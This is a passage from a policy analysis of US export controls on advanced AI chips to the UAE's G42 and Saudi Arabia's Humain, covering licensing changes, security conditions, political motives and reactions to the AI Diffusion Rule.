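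Government agencies got approval automatically, but state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees did not. BIS didn't explain the distinction, which has a large effect in a country where the state owns many of the biggest firms. For example, the telecoms company e& would have to apply, and officials could then ask about its dealings with Huawei. The armed forces don't face such questions, even though they have trained with China's air force.

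### Getting onto the list

A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal answer on how the rules apply to it. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must notify the company within five more days and, if the answer is yes, start adding its name.

Officials judge each request on American security and foreign policy interests, taking into account the company's "compliance capabilities and track record". BIS set no minimum standard for either. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that some Emirati companies built for earlier licences to influence what officials expect of later applicants. If so, G42's system could become an unofficial requirement for its competitors, which is close to what a G42 executive asked for in 2024.

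The Pentagon, where some officials had distrusted G42, has no formal part in these decisions, though the Commerce Secretary can ask for its view.

BIS left MGX off the list, but in the explanation that precedes the rule's legal text, it wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that the legal text itself does not include this promise, so MGX's suppliers still need approval for each transaction. BIS can therefore attach security conditions to MGX's chips that it can no longer attach to new chips for G42. It did not explain why it singled out MGX for help or why it kept the company off the list.

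### Nine months to become American

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days. According to BIS's explanation, they will have to apply through the ordinary procedure to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. In the list itself, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS can therefore renew the approval whether or not the companies become American, but it has to act in either case, which gives it a chance to look at what G42 did with its chips in the meantime.

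Nobody outside the two governments can be sure what G42 has to do, because BIS didn't define what it means by a US company. The term could mean a company that incorporates in the United States, moves its headquarters there, or has mostly American owners. Elsewhere in its chip rules, BIS usually looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. By that test, a new subsidiary in Delaware wouldn't be enough, since G42's parent is Sheikh Tahnoon's private investment firm in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials have reportedly promised something more demanding, that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

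G42 seems to have started looking for those investors. Days after the rule, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was considering selling some shares to Americans. On 4 September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. According to TNW's summary of that report, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, the options included an American majority shareholder or a new vehicle set up in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

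Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that G42 was also in talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. The company may therefore want American shareholders partly for their money. Its existing American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence but not control.

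BIS listed the eight American companies by regulation, with no expiry date, and could remove them the same way. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a licence into a property right, the only arrangement that never needs renewing.

It's also unclear how much safer the chips would be. American owners would bring G42 more firmly under US law, and American directors would have more to lose from a violation. But a majority stake held by passive investment funds could satisfy a loose definition without putting anyone new in charge of checking customers. If the Emirati side kept day-to-day control, very little about the servers would change.

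### Conditions that ended and controls that remain

New chips going to listed buyers no longer need a licence, so BIS cannot attach licence conditions to them. The "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of November 2025 no longer apply to those shipments. Until at least April, BIS also cannot hold back the next batch while it checks the last one.

Chips that arrived under earlier licences may still be subject to those licences' conditions, because the rule contains no clause releasing buyers from terms they had already accepted. G42 could therefore have identical chips in the same building under different obligations.

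Several controls remain:

- Sellers still need a licence where BIS restricts the end use or the end user, for instance because a recipient is on the Entity List. BIS warned that a place on the approved list does not override these restrictions.
- Nobody may knowingly help with a violation. Morgan Lewis notes that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't ignore obvious warning signs.
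- The US export control officer stays in the UAE.
- G42's contract with Microsoft doesn't depend on export licences, so its customer checks continue, but it covers Microsoft's technology rather than every chip G42 buys.

Diverting chips to China is still illegal, but American officials may find it harder to detect. Under a licence, they could demand regular reports even from a buyer they had no reason to suspect. Without one, they depend more on tips, visits and what G42 chooses to share. The tracking system that G42 announced in February would therefore be more useful now than when it was proposed as a safeguard on top of licensing.

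BIS expects the whole package to cut licence applications by about 50 a year and save $950 in paperwork. Those numbers are small, but each application gave officials a chance to set terms and could cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Whether Chinese companies can rent the chips

The analysts Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy criticised the July change more strongly in their Just Security article. They argued that it removed limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, because those limits came from export licences that no longer applied.

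That was a fair reading in July for new chips going to listed buyers. BIS's July rule had no ban on Chinese users like the one in Microsoft's 2024 licence. The general restrictions on weapons work and blacklisted companies still applied, but they did not cover most ordinary Chinese software companies.

The argument became much weaker in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its worldwide control on data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS put the control in part 744 of its regulations, which approval in the UAE does not override, and mentions no exemption for Emirati buyers in its summary of the rule. So a seller that knows G42 will use new chips to supply Chinese companies on this scale needs a licence, even though G42 is on the approved list.

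The rule also applies to data centres that were already serving such customers. According to Morrison Foerster, they have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm also says that BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users are contestable. It is therefore debatable how free Emirati data centres were to take Chinese customers between July and November.

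The new control is still looser than the old licence in some respects. It applies only above a threshold, exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, and depends on what the seller knows. It covers only companies, whereas Microsoft's licence also covered individuals in China. A Chinese developer that rents through a front company in a third country would break the rule, but the rule could be enforced only if someone discovered the arrangement. Just Security also warned that Washington would see less of what happens in Gulf data centres, and the November rule does little to change that.

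Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, publicly called some of the critical commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new export status would make AI more secure (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, he said the key word was "verified" and spoke of a control regime that combined export controls with cybersecurity and physical security.

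He has a point, because Core42 must soon persuade BIS to renew its approval and a scandal over Chinese customers would ruin its chances. That gives the company a reason to behave well, but verifying that it does requires someone outside G42 to see the records, and the July rule created no new duty to show them.

### Why Washington eased the rules

The official explanation is mainly about Iran. Commerce attributed the change to the UAE's support for the American war against Iran and its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). In the rule, BIS credited the UAE with a "key role" in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

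Libnanews (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the UAE helped by carrying out dozens of air strikes on Iran, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. TNW repeats the *Journal*'s report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. That would fit a bargain over chips, but it doesn't prove there was one.

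The war is the best explanation for the timing. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for this change for years, and previous administrations had refused because they feared leaks to China. The war also explains why the package covered military equipment and the Emirati armed forces. It doesn't explain why G42 has to change nationality, or why BIS promised to view MGX favourably.

G42 and its supporters prefer to credit the UAE's compliance for the change, and some evidence supports them. In March, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress on its controlled data centres, according to Bloomberg Government. The list also includes only two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, which have worked under American conditions for longer than most.

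But the record under the 2025 framework was very short, since the first shipment reached the UAE in May, two months before the rule. G42 had used H100s under licence since 2024, but outsiders haven't seen the results of any inspections. It would also be odd for officials who were satisfied with G42's compliance to ask for a change of ownership, so the deadline seems to reflect remaining distrust.

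Investment had already influenced chip approvals in 2025, and it probably helped again. The two governments discussed both investment and chips at their March meeting, where the UAE reaffirmed its $1.4 trillion pledge and the United States called its own commitments "ironclad", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. In July, the Emirati trade minister told Bloomberg that the investment was ahead of schedule. In the rule, BIS cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment as if it had already arrived, whereas Semafor describes a similar sum as a pledge. The promise to MGX also fits this explanation, since MGX is a technology investor. Still, the UAE made its pledge more than a year before the rule, and during that year the investment helped it get licences but did not exempt it from needing them.

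The most damaging explanation concerns the Trump family's businesses. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial four days before Trump's inauguration. The stake in World Liberty, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, cost half a billion dollars. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of the company and Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

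G42 and MGX also had links to World Liberty. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The staff report cites a Bloomberg estimate that even a 4% return would earn $80 million a year, about $30 million of which would go to the Trump family. Il Foglio reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision "corrupt".

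These dealings created a serious conflict of interest, but the evidence that they caused the July rule is circumstantial. The staff report is partisan and predates the rule. One of the ten policies it lists as benefiting the UAE is the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which benefited buyers worldwide. The timing also makes the link less clear, because the World Liberty purchase did not bring G42 quick access. G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its 35,000 chips and 18 months for the exemption.

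At a congressional hearing in February, Under Secretary Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Helberg's answer is reasonable for chip sales in general but less convincing for the unexplained promise to MGX, which Senate Banking Democrats describe as owned and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon.

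These motives are hard to separate because the same few people are involved in all of them. In late August, Witkoff met Sheikh Tahnoon to discuss the next steps on Iran, according to Axios' *Witkoff meets powerful UAE official amid crackdown on Iran* (2026). Witkoff's family co-founded World Liberty. Tahnoon chairs G42, runs Emirati national security policy and is linked to the company that bought nearly half of World Liberty.

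The UAE asked for years to escape the stricter treatment, and its main AI company can now get chips on lighter terms. In exchange, it seems to have offered mostly military help and money. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

### Data centres in a war zone

The war that helped the UAE get its chips has also made the country a riskier place to put them. According to a July article in Just Security, data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles. At the time, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just hit its Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and others on the Abu Dhabi campus.

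The attacks undermine the main commercial argument for building data centres in the UAE, which was speed. Before the war, developers there took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. The analysts modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, which they consider relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States.

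The effect on demand is less certain. Just Security reports signs of weaker interest in the most advanced chips across the Gulf, and predicts that large cloud companies will hesitate before building more there. But some of the change predates the war. Saudi officials were already talking more about using AI than about training new models, and many recent Gulf deals apply existing technology to banking or industry. Satellite images suggested that work on Stargate UAE was continuing.

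Emirati money is also going abroad. MGX recently increased its commitment to a data centre in Paris built around Mistral, a French AI company. The analysts think the UAE wants to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. That may be right for AI models, but the investment does little to replace Nvidia because Mistral doesn't make chips.

The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, denied any such intention when the first chips arrived. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," he said in The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). An ambassador to Washington could hardly say otherwise, but the war makes his statement somewhat more credible, because a country that relies on American help against Iranian missiles has a strong reason not to annoy Washington by buying from Huawei.

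Yousef Al Otaiba was still making the case in October, citing continued investment and new security agreements despite the conflict (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*).

Chip deliveries to the UAE are hard to track. Just Security found that only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42 before the July rule. Later reports give construction targets instead of chip counts. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected to start operating in 2026, as originally planned.

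## Saudi Arabia: Humain's chips and the promises attached

Sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia since November 2023, as they have for the UAE. The kingdom's main buyer, Humain, is much younger than G42. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to build data centres, rent out computing power and develop Arabic-language AI models. By then, G42 had spent two years answering American questions about China. Humain had no such history, but it also had no record of complying with American conditions.

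### From launch to licence

The supply deals came with Humain's launch, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Nvidia said that Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of AI data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). AMD (2025) announced a similar plan, in which it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of capacity. These were commercial plans, and the chips still needed export licences.

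The deals seem to have included little on security. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, described the detailed 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 as the model to follow. In June 2025 he thought the new Gulf agreements were not yet that specific, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises interviews from a technology talk show.

Humain waited six months for its licence, which came in the same week in November as a much larger deal between Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion and agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks. Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, and the two countries signed a defence agreement and a memorandum on AI. With so much else agreed that week,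 nobody outside the talks can tell how much Humain's security promises contributed to the approval.

The Commerce Department approved the chip sales on 19 November (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

### 35,000 chips against 600,000

On the day of the approval, Humain announced a plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, spread across Saudi Arabia and the United States. Its press release did not give the split (HUMAIN, 2025). The licence covered about 6% of the total, but this figure overstates the gap because chips that Humain installs in American data centres need no export licence. If half of the 600,000 went to Saudi Arabia, the licence would cover nearly 12% of the Saudi share.

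"Up to 600,000" chips was also the maximum in a plan, not an order. At the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 600,000 chips would need 1.2 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity Humain and Nvidia had announced in May.

Humain's first chips arrived within weeks. Young (2025), in *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*, reported the delivery in December 2025 but did not say how many chips it included. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said his team would have everything running before the new year. Just Security later wrote that some government services were reportedly using the new hardware. The UAE's ambassador did not confirm the first deliveries under the Emirati framework until the following May, so Saudi Arabia may have received its chips before the UAE did, despite starting later.

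By September 2026, Humain was selling computing power from three American chipmakers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) describes a cloud service that runs on Nvidia's B300 systems and already has government and business customers. Humain was also running AMD's MI355X chips, and Adobe was moving some of its regional work onto Humain's Qualcomm chips. These accounts come from company announcements at a trade show, which are good evidence that the services exist but don't show how much of the 35,000-chip allowance Humain has used.

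The clearest figures are for chips still to come. In October 2026, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 chips. The first 6,000 or so are B300s, which Humain planned to start installing before the end of the year. The other 21,000 are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and would follow in mid-2027, subject to final agreements. According to EconoTimes, Humain didn't say whether this capacity counts towards its earlier targets.

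That plan may not fit under the licence. The Commerce Department set the limit in GB300-equivalents, which suggests that a faster chip uses up more of it. If officials counted each B300 as one GB300 and each Rubin as more than about 1.4, the 27,000 chips would exceed the whole allowance, even without counting the chips that arrived earlier. Humain or its suppliers would then have to ask BIS for a larger allowance in 2027, and BIS could review Humain's conduct before approving it.

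Humain may not be ready for many more chips anyway. In September 2026, Humain and DataVolt had only started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). A month later, Humain was still looking for a contractor for a 100-megawatt centre in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

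In November 2026, a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million would pay for chips to fill about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Based on the number of chips per megawatt in Humain's October plan, 25 megawatts would power roughly 7,500 to 11,000 chips.

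American licensing was therefore probably not the only thing holding Humain back by late 2026, and perhaps not the main one. But the causes are hard to separate, since a company unsure of its next licence has less reason to build early. Humain's own plans may also have been vague. Just Security describes a Saudi podcast in May 2026 on which Humain's executives gave few specifics about the build-out and drew some mockery online.

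### What Humain and the kingdom promised

The licence commits Humain to the same unpublished security and reporting requirements as G42. It isn't public whether Humain admits inspectors or gives BIS lists of its customers.

The Saudi government also gave assurances, which a draft US rule in 2026 cited as a precedent for sales to other countries. The public documents from November 2025 reveal little about what the Saudis promised. The White House says that the AI memorandum protects American technology from "foreign influence", but doesn't name China or explain how the protection works. The joint statement by Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister is even less specific. As quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*, it covers the supply of advanced semiconductors and "shared security commitments" but doesn't mention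 inspections, reporting or limits on Chinese customers. The private assurances may be stricter, but the public ones are too vague for an official to tell whether Saudi Arabia has broken them.

Humain's clearest promise was that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. In late October 2025, three weeks before the approval, Amin told Bloomberg at an investment conference in Riyadh that this was one of the detailed guarantees his company had given American officials. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

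Humain gave up less by making the promise than it might seem. In May 2025, BIS had issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips that the law firm Crowell & Moring reads as effectively banning anyone from using them, including companies outside the United States. The firm says the guidance also covers comparable chips from other Chinese companies. A Saudi company that filled a data centre with Ascends would therefore have risked American penalties even without the promise. Humain was also only five months old, so unlike G42, it probably had little Chinese hardware to discard.

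Still, Amin went further than the guidance required, because he ruled out Huawei equipment in general, and Huawei also sells network switches, storage and ordinary servers. Humain's later purchases fit the promise. For example, its AMD chips are connected by networking equipment from the American company Cisco, though Huawei could have supplied similar equipment. Companies don't announce everything they buy, so these purchases don't prove that Humain kept the promise, but they are better evidence than the interview.

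A promise to avoid Huawei also does not prevent a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in Riyadh. That risk matters more for Humain than for a company serving only Saudi customers, because Humain wants to sell computing power abroad. Its planned 250-megawatt data centre with the American cloud company Together AI would serve both Saudi and foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). BIS's November 2026 control on large-scale services to Chinese companies applies in Saudi Arabia too.

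### How Saudi Arabia's position differs from the UAE's

The US treated Humain and G42 alike in November 2025, but in July 2026 BIS let G42 and other named buyers in the UAE receive chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia has no approved-entity list, so each sale to Humain still needs a licence, and BIS can set new terms every time. The kingdom now faces tighter American control than the UAE, even though American officials had worried for years mainly about the UAE's ties to China.

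The UAE's upgrade gives Riyadh an obvious argument for the same treatment. In the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) noted that the UAE was the only country in its new group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia is outside them too, and BIS has now shown that it will waive this requirement for a friendly country. Just Security wrote that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states "will no doubt seek a similar arrangement" and doubted that a rule favouring the UAE over them could last.

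That prediction does not show that Riyadh has asked. If it did ask, it had not succeeded by late November 2026, when Saudi buyers still had no exemption. The main official reason for the UAE's upgrade was its support in the war against Iran, so Washington could refuse Saudi Arabia without finding fault with Humain's security.

Saudi Arabia has also been slower to join American arrangements for the AI supply chain. When the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, Qatar was already a member and Saudi Arabia wasn't. Under Secretary Helberg said talks about Saudi entry were in the "early stages", according to The National (2026). Varghese adds in *Major move* that Helberg had held a first round of discussions with Riyadh that week and pointed to the two countries' substantial existing AI deal. The delay is weak evidence of Saudi reluctance, since Helberg didn't say whether Washington planned to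 invite the kingdom.

The biggest practical difference may be the role of American cloud companies. In the UAE, Microsoft can enforce security duties through its contract with G42. Humain deals with several American companies, mostly as suppliers, partners or tenants:

- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed to install and run up to 150,000 AI chips in a dedicated zone in Riyadh.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to develop data centres with Humain, including one of more than 500 megawatts, to train and run its Grok models.
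- An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October 2026 plan, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported.

As in the UAE, having American companies run the chips offers some protection, but much of that protection is not yet in place. ServerNews reports that the first 50 megawatts of the AWS zone should open by 2028, and the October customer's chips would not be running before mid-2027. Humain currently runs its own cloud, and for the chips in it, American officials depend mainly on the licence and Humain's reports.

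Humain also announced a long-term collaboration with Microsoft in 2026. Enforceable duties like those in the G42 agreement would narrow the gap between the two countries, but TelecomTV describes the deal only as a strategic collaboration on AI.

### Chinese cloud services and models outside Humain

Amin spoke only for Humain, and Chinese technology firms had established themselves elsewhere in the kingdom before it existed. Alibaba entered the Saudi cloud market in 2022 through a joint venture with STC, a telecoms company controlled by the PIF, the fund behind Humain. Huawei opened a group of data centres in Riyadh in 2023 to sell cloud services to the government and businesses.

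Humain has an even closer connection to Chinese AI through Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, whose stake in Humain is 49%, according to Nexithon Technologies. In 2024, Aramco's venture capital arm invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that the United States added to the Entity List in January 2025. In early 2025, Aramco's chief executive praised the results the company was getting from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model.

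These cases carry different risks. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so Aramco can run one on its own servers without sending data to China or giving a Chinese company access to American chips. A Saudi ministry that puts its records on Huawei's cloud takes a bigger risk with its data, but that doesn't divert any Nvidia chips either. The Zhipu investment is closer to what worries Washington, because it helped fund a company that the United States later blacklisted. But none of this is evidence that Humain broke a promise.

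They also all predate the November 2025 partnership. They show that Saudi Arabia was using Chinese suppliers while it sought American chips, but not whether it has cut back since. They don't show whether it was hedging against American conditions, either. Chinese cloud companies often compete on price, and Aramco may simply have liked a good free model.

Humain itself has looked outside the United States for AI models, agreeing in 2026 to develop AI for Saudi Arabia and the wider region with France's Mistral. That gives it an alternative to American models without upsetting officials who worry about China. Its chip supply is much less independent of the United States. ServerNews suggests that buying from AMD, Qualcomm and others gives Humain more flexibility, but these suppliers are all American, as are G42's alternatives to Nvidia. Humain is nevertheless increasing its commitment to them.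 With AMD and Cisco, it plans up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 and as much as a gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

Saudi Arabia appears to accept American conditions for advanced chips while leaving the rest of its technology market open to China. Humain has agreed to the licence terms, and its purchases have consistently been American. Its acceptance has been tested less than G42's, because it has not yet visibly given up anything valuable to keep its promises, such as a well-paying Chinese tenant. The published terms do not require Saudi Arabia to give up Chinese cloud services or models. Keeping them looks more like ordinary business than a deliberate hedge, though the country would still have them if relations with Washington soured.

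## Proposals to put conditions on every foreign buyer

G42 and Humain each negotiated with the US government over their own chips, but American officials and lawmakers have also tried to set terms for buyers almost everywhere. The Biden administration issued a worldwide rule in January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The Trump administration drafted another in early 2026 but never issued it. A bill in Congress would require some way of checking where exported chips end up, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The evidence is therefore mostly about what buyers say about proposed conditions, which can differ a lot from what they do once conditions apply.

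### The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Buyers from 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could skip the licence by signing a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to outsiders. Officials would by default deny licences for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Everyone else fell into a middle tier, which included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Switzerland and most of the European Union.

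Each middle-tier country got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of applications until a country had used up its quota and refuse them after that. There were two ways to get more, both of which involved accepting more supervision.

| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit, in H100s | What the US would get in return |
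|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a licence | About 1,700 per buyer per year | A signed statement |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 for the whole country by the end of 2027 | A review of each sale |
| Ordinary licence, after the government gives assurances | Up to about 100,000 for the whole country | Commitments from the government as well |
| Approval as a data-centre operator in one country | About 40,000 per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Security standards, customer lists and audits |

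An approved operator's chips did not count against the national quota, so a Polish or Emirati company could have bought several times its country's quota if it let American officials inspect its business.

Companies from the United States and other partner countries could get a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world, but BIS let them put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A middle-tier country could therefore host only a small part of Microsoft's or Google's capacity, even if its government welcomed them.

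### What approved operators would have accepted

The standards for approved operators were far more detailed than anything the United States has published about the Gulf licences. Every six months, an operator would have had to report how many chips it held and where. Operators approved for a single country would also have had to list their current customers. BIS could have reviewed operators' records on site and audited their facilities.

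The physical rules barred windows in server rooms and required each site to have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time. An accredited outside assessor would check computer security every year against a demanding US government standard for cloud services. That standard draws on SP 800-53, the catalogue from which G42 says it adopted more than 100 controls.

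Operators also had to show that they did not depend on Chinese suppliers for AI chips or advanced networking equipment, and to report joint ventures with Chinese companies. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

Even a middle-tier company that complied fully would not have received equal treatment. It still needed BIS's permission to train the most powerful class of AI models outside the partner countries. BIS also tied single-country approvals to an agreement between the two governments. If either government cancelled the agreement, BIS could withdraw the approval, and a fully compliant company could lose its supply because of a diplomatic dispute.

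If BIS had enforced the rule, it would have been an unusually good test of buyers' attitudes. A company that applied for approval would have been choosing audits over a quota, and the list of approved operators would have been public.

### Complaints from the middle tier

European governments objected within days, mostly to how the rule ranked them. It put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and should be able to buy chips without limits.

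Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the EU's single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Goods normally move freely between Germany and Poland, but a German company that had bought chips under the partner exemption would have needed American permission to pass them to a Polish company.

Poland objected to its ranking. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry's press office said it had not been consulted. The Polish foreign ministry then got the US to promise political and technical consultations. Gawkowski's deputy conceded that the limits might not halt AI work in Poland in the short term.

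The Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs hired Akin Gump, a large Washington law and lobbying firm, to win full access to US AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips* puts the cost at half a million francs. Some of that may have been for lobbying against US tariffs, which Swiss newspapers reported was also part of the contract. The economics minister, Guy Parmelin, took a friendlier line than Gawkowski. Swissinfo reports that he said restricting Swiss research institutes would be an "own goal" for the United States, because Americans use what the institutes produce.

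CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, a statement from a Swiss technology policy group, seems to overstate how much the quota would have hurt Switzerland. It converted the quota into about 16,500 chips a year and warned that the 20 largest companies could use up 60% of that by taking 500 chips each. But each of those companies could have bought three times as many under the small-purchase exemption without using any of the national quota.

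Large research computers were a more serious concern. The country's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips, and replacing it could have used much of the quota. But its operator told Swissinfo that it had enough chips for now and was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the restrictions with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in early 2025 and said afterward that the Americans planned to take Israel off the restricted list. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reported that the US administration was much less encouraging. India also objected to the limits.

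Singapore was more restrained in public. Its foreign minister told parliament that the country needed advanced chips itself and so had to monitor the export rules of the countries that control them, and that the rule was still open for comment, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Oral Reply to SQ 18 Feb 2025* (2025). The Ministry of Trade and Industry expected little effect on the country's chip factories, which make older types, and treated access to chips like the H100 as a separate question, according to its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*. Singapore had a lot to lose from annoying either Washington or Beijing, so its mild tone is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to a binding quota.

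These governments wanted more chips and a better classification. Polish officials, for example, objected to their country's classification and the lack of consultation, but not to the audits and customer lists that a Polish operator might have faced. This suggests that inspections were not their most urgent grievance, but not that they would have accepted them. The security standards applied only to companies that sought approval, and no European operator had yet had to disclose its records. Officials who had just learned of a quota would also probably object to it before raising details such as guard patrols.

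### Predictions that buyers would leave

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, also opposed it, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. Both wanted more chip sales, so their objections are poor evidence of what buyers would do.

Others predicted that the rule would drive customers away. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) relayed a warning from industry experts, first published in the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, that the limits could push affected countries towards Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that middle-tier countries would gradually build enough computing capacity of their own to reduce their dependence on Washington, without openly rebelling. It also predicted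 that they would rely more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the rule did not control.

The CSIS prediction is plausible, because a country can resent a quota and still need American chips for years. But nobody could test it, because BIS never enforced the quotas. Poland and Switzerland asked to buy more from America, and hiring a Washington law firm is not a sign that a country is preparing to stop buying American chips.

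### Eighteen months from non-enforcement to removal

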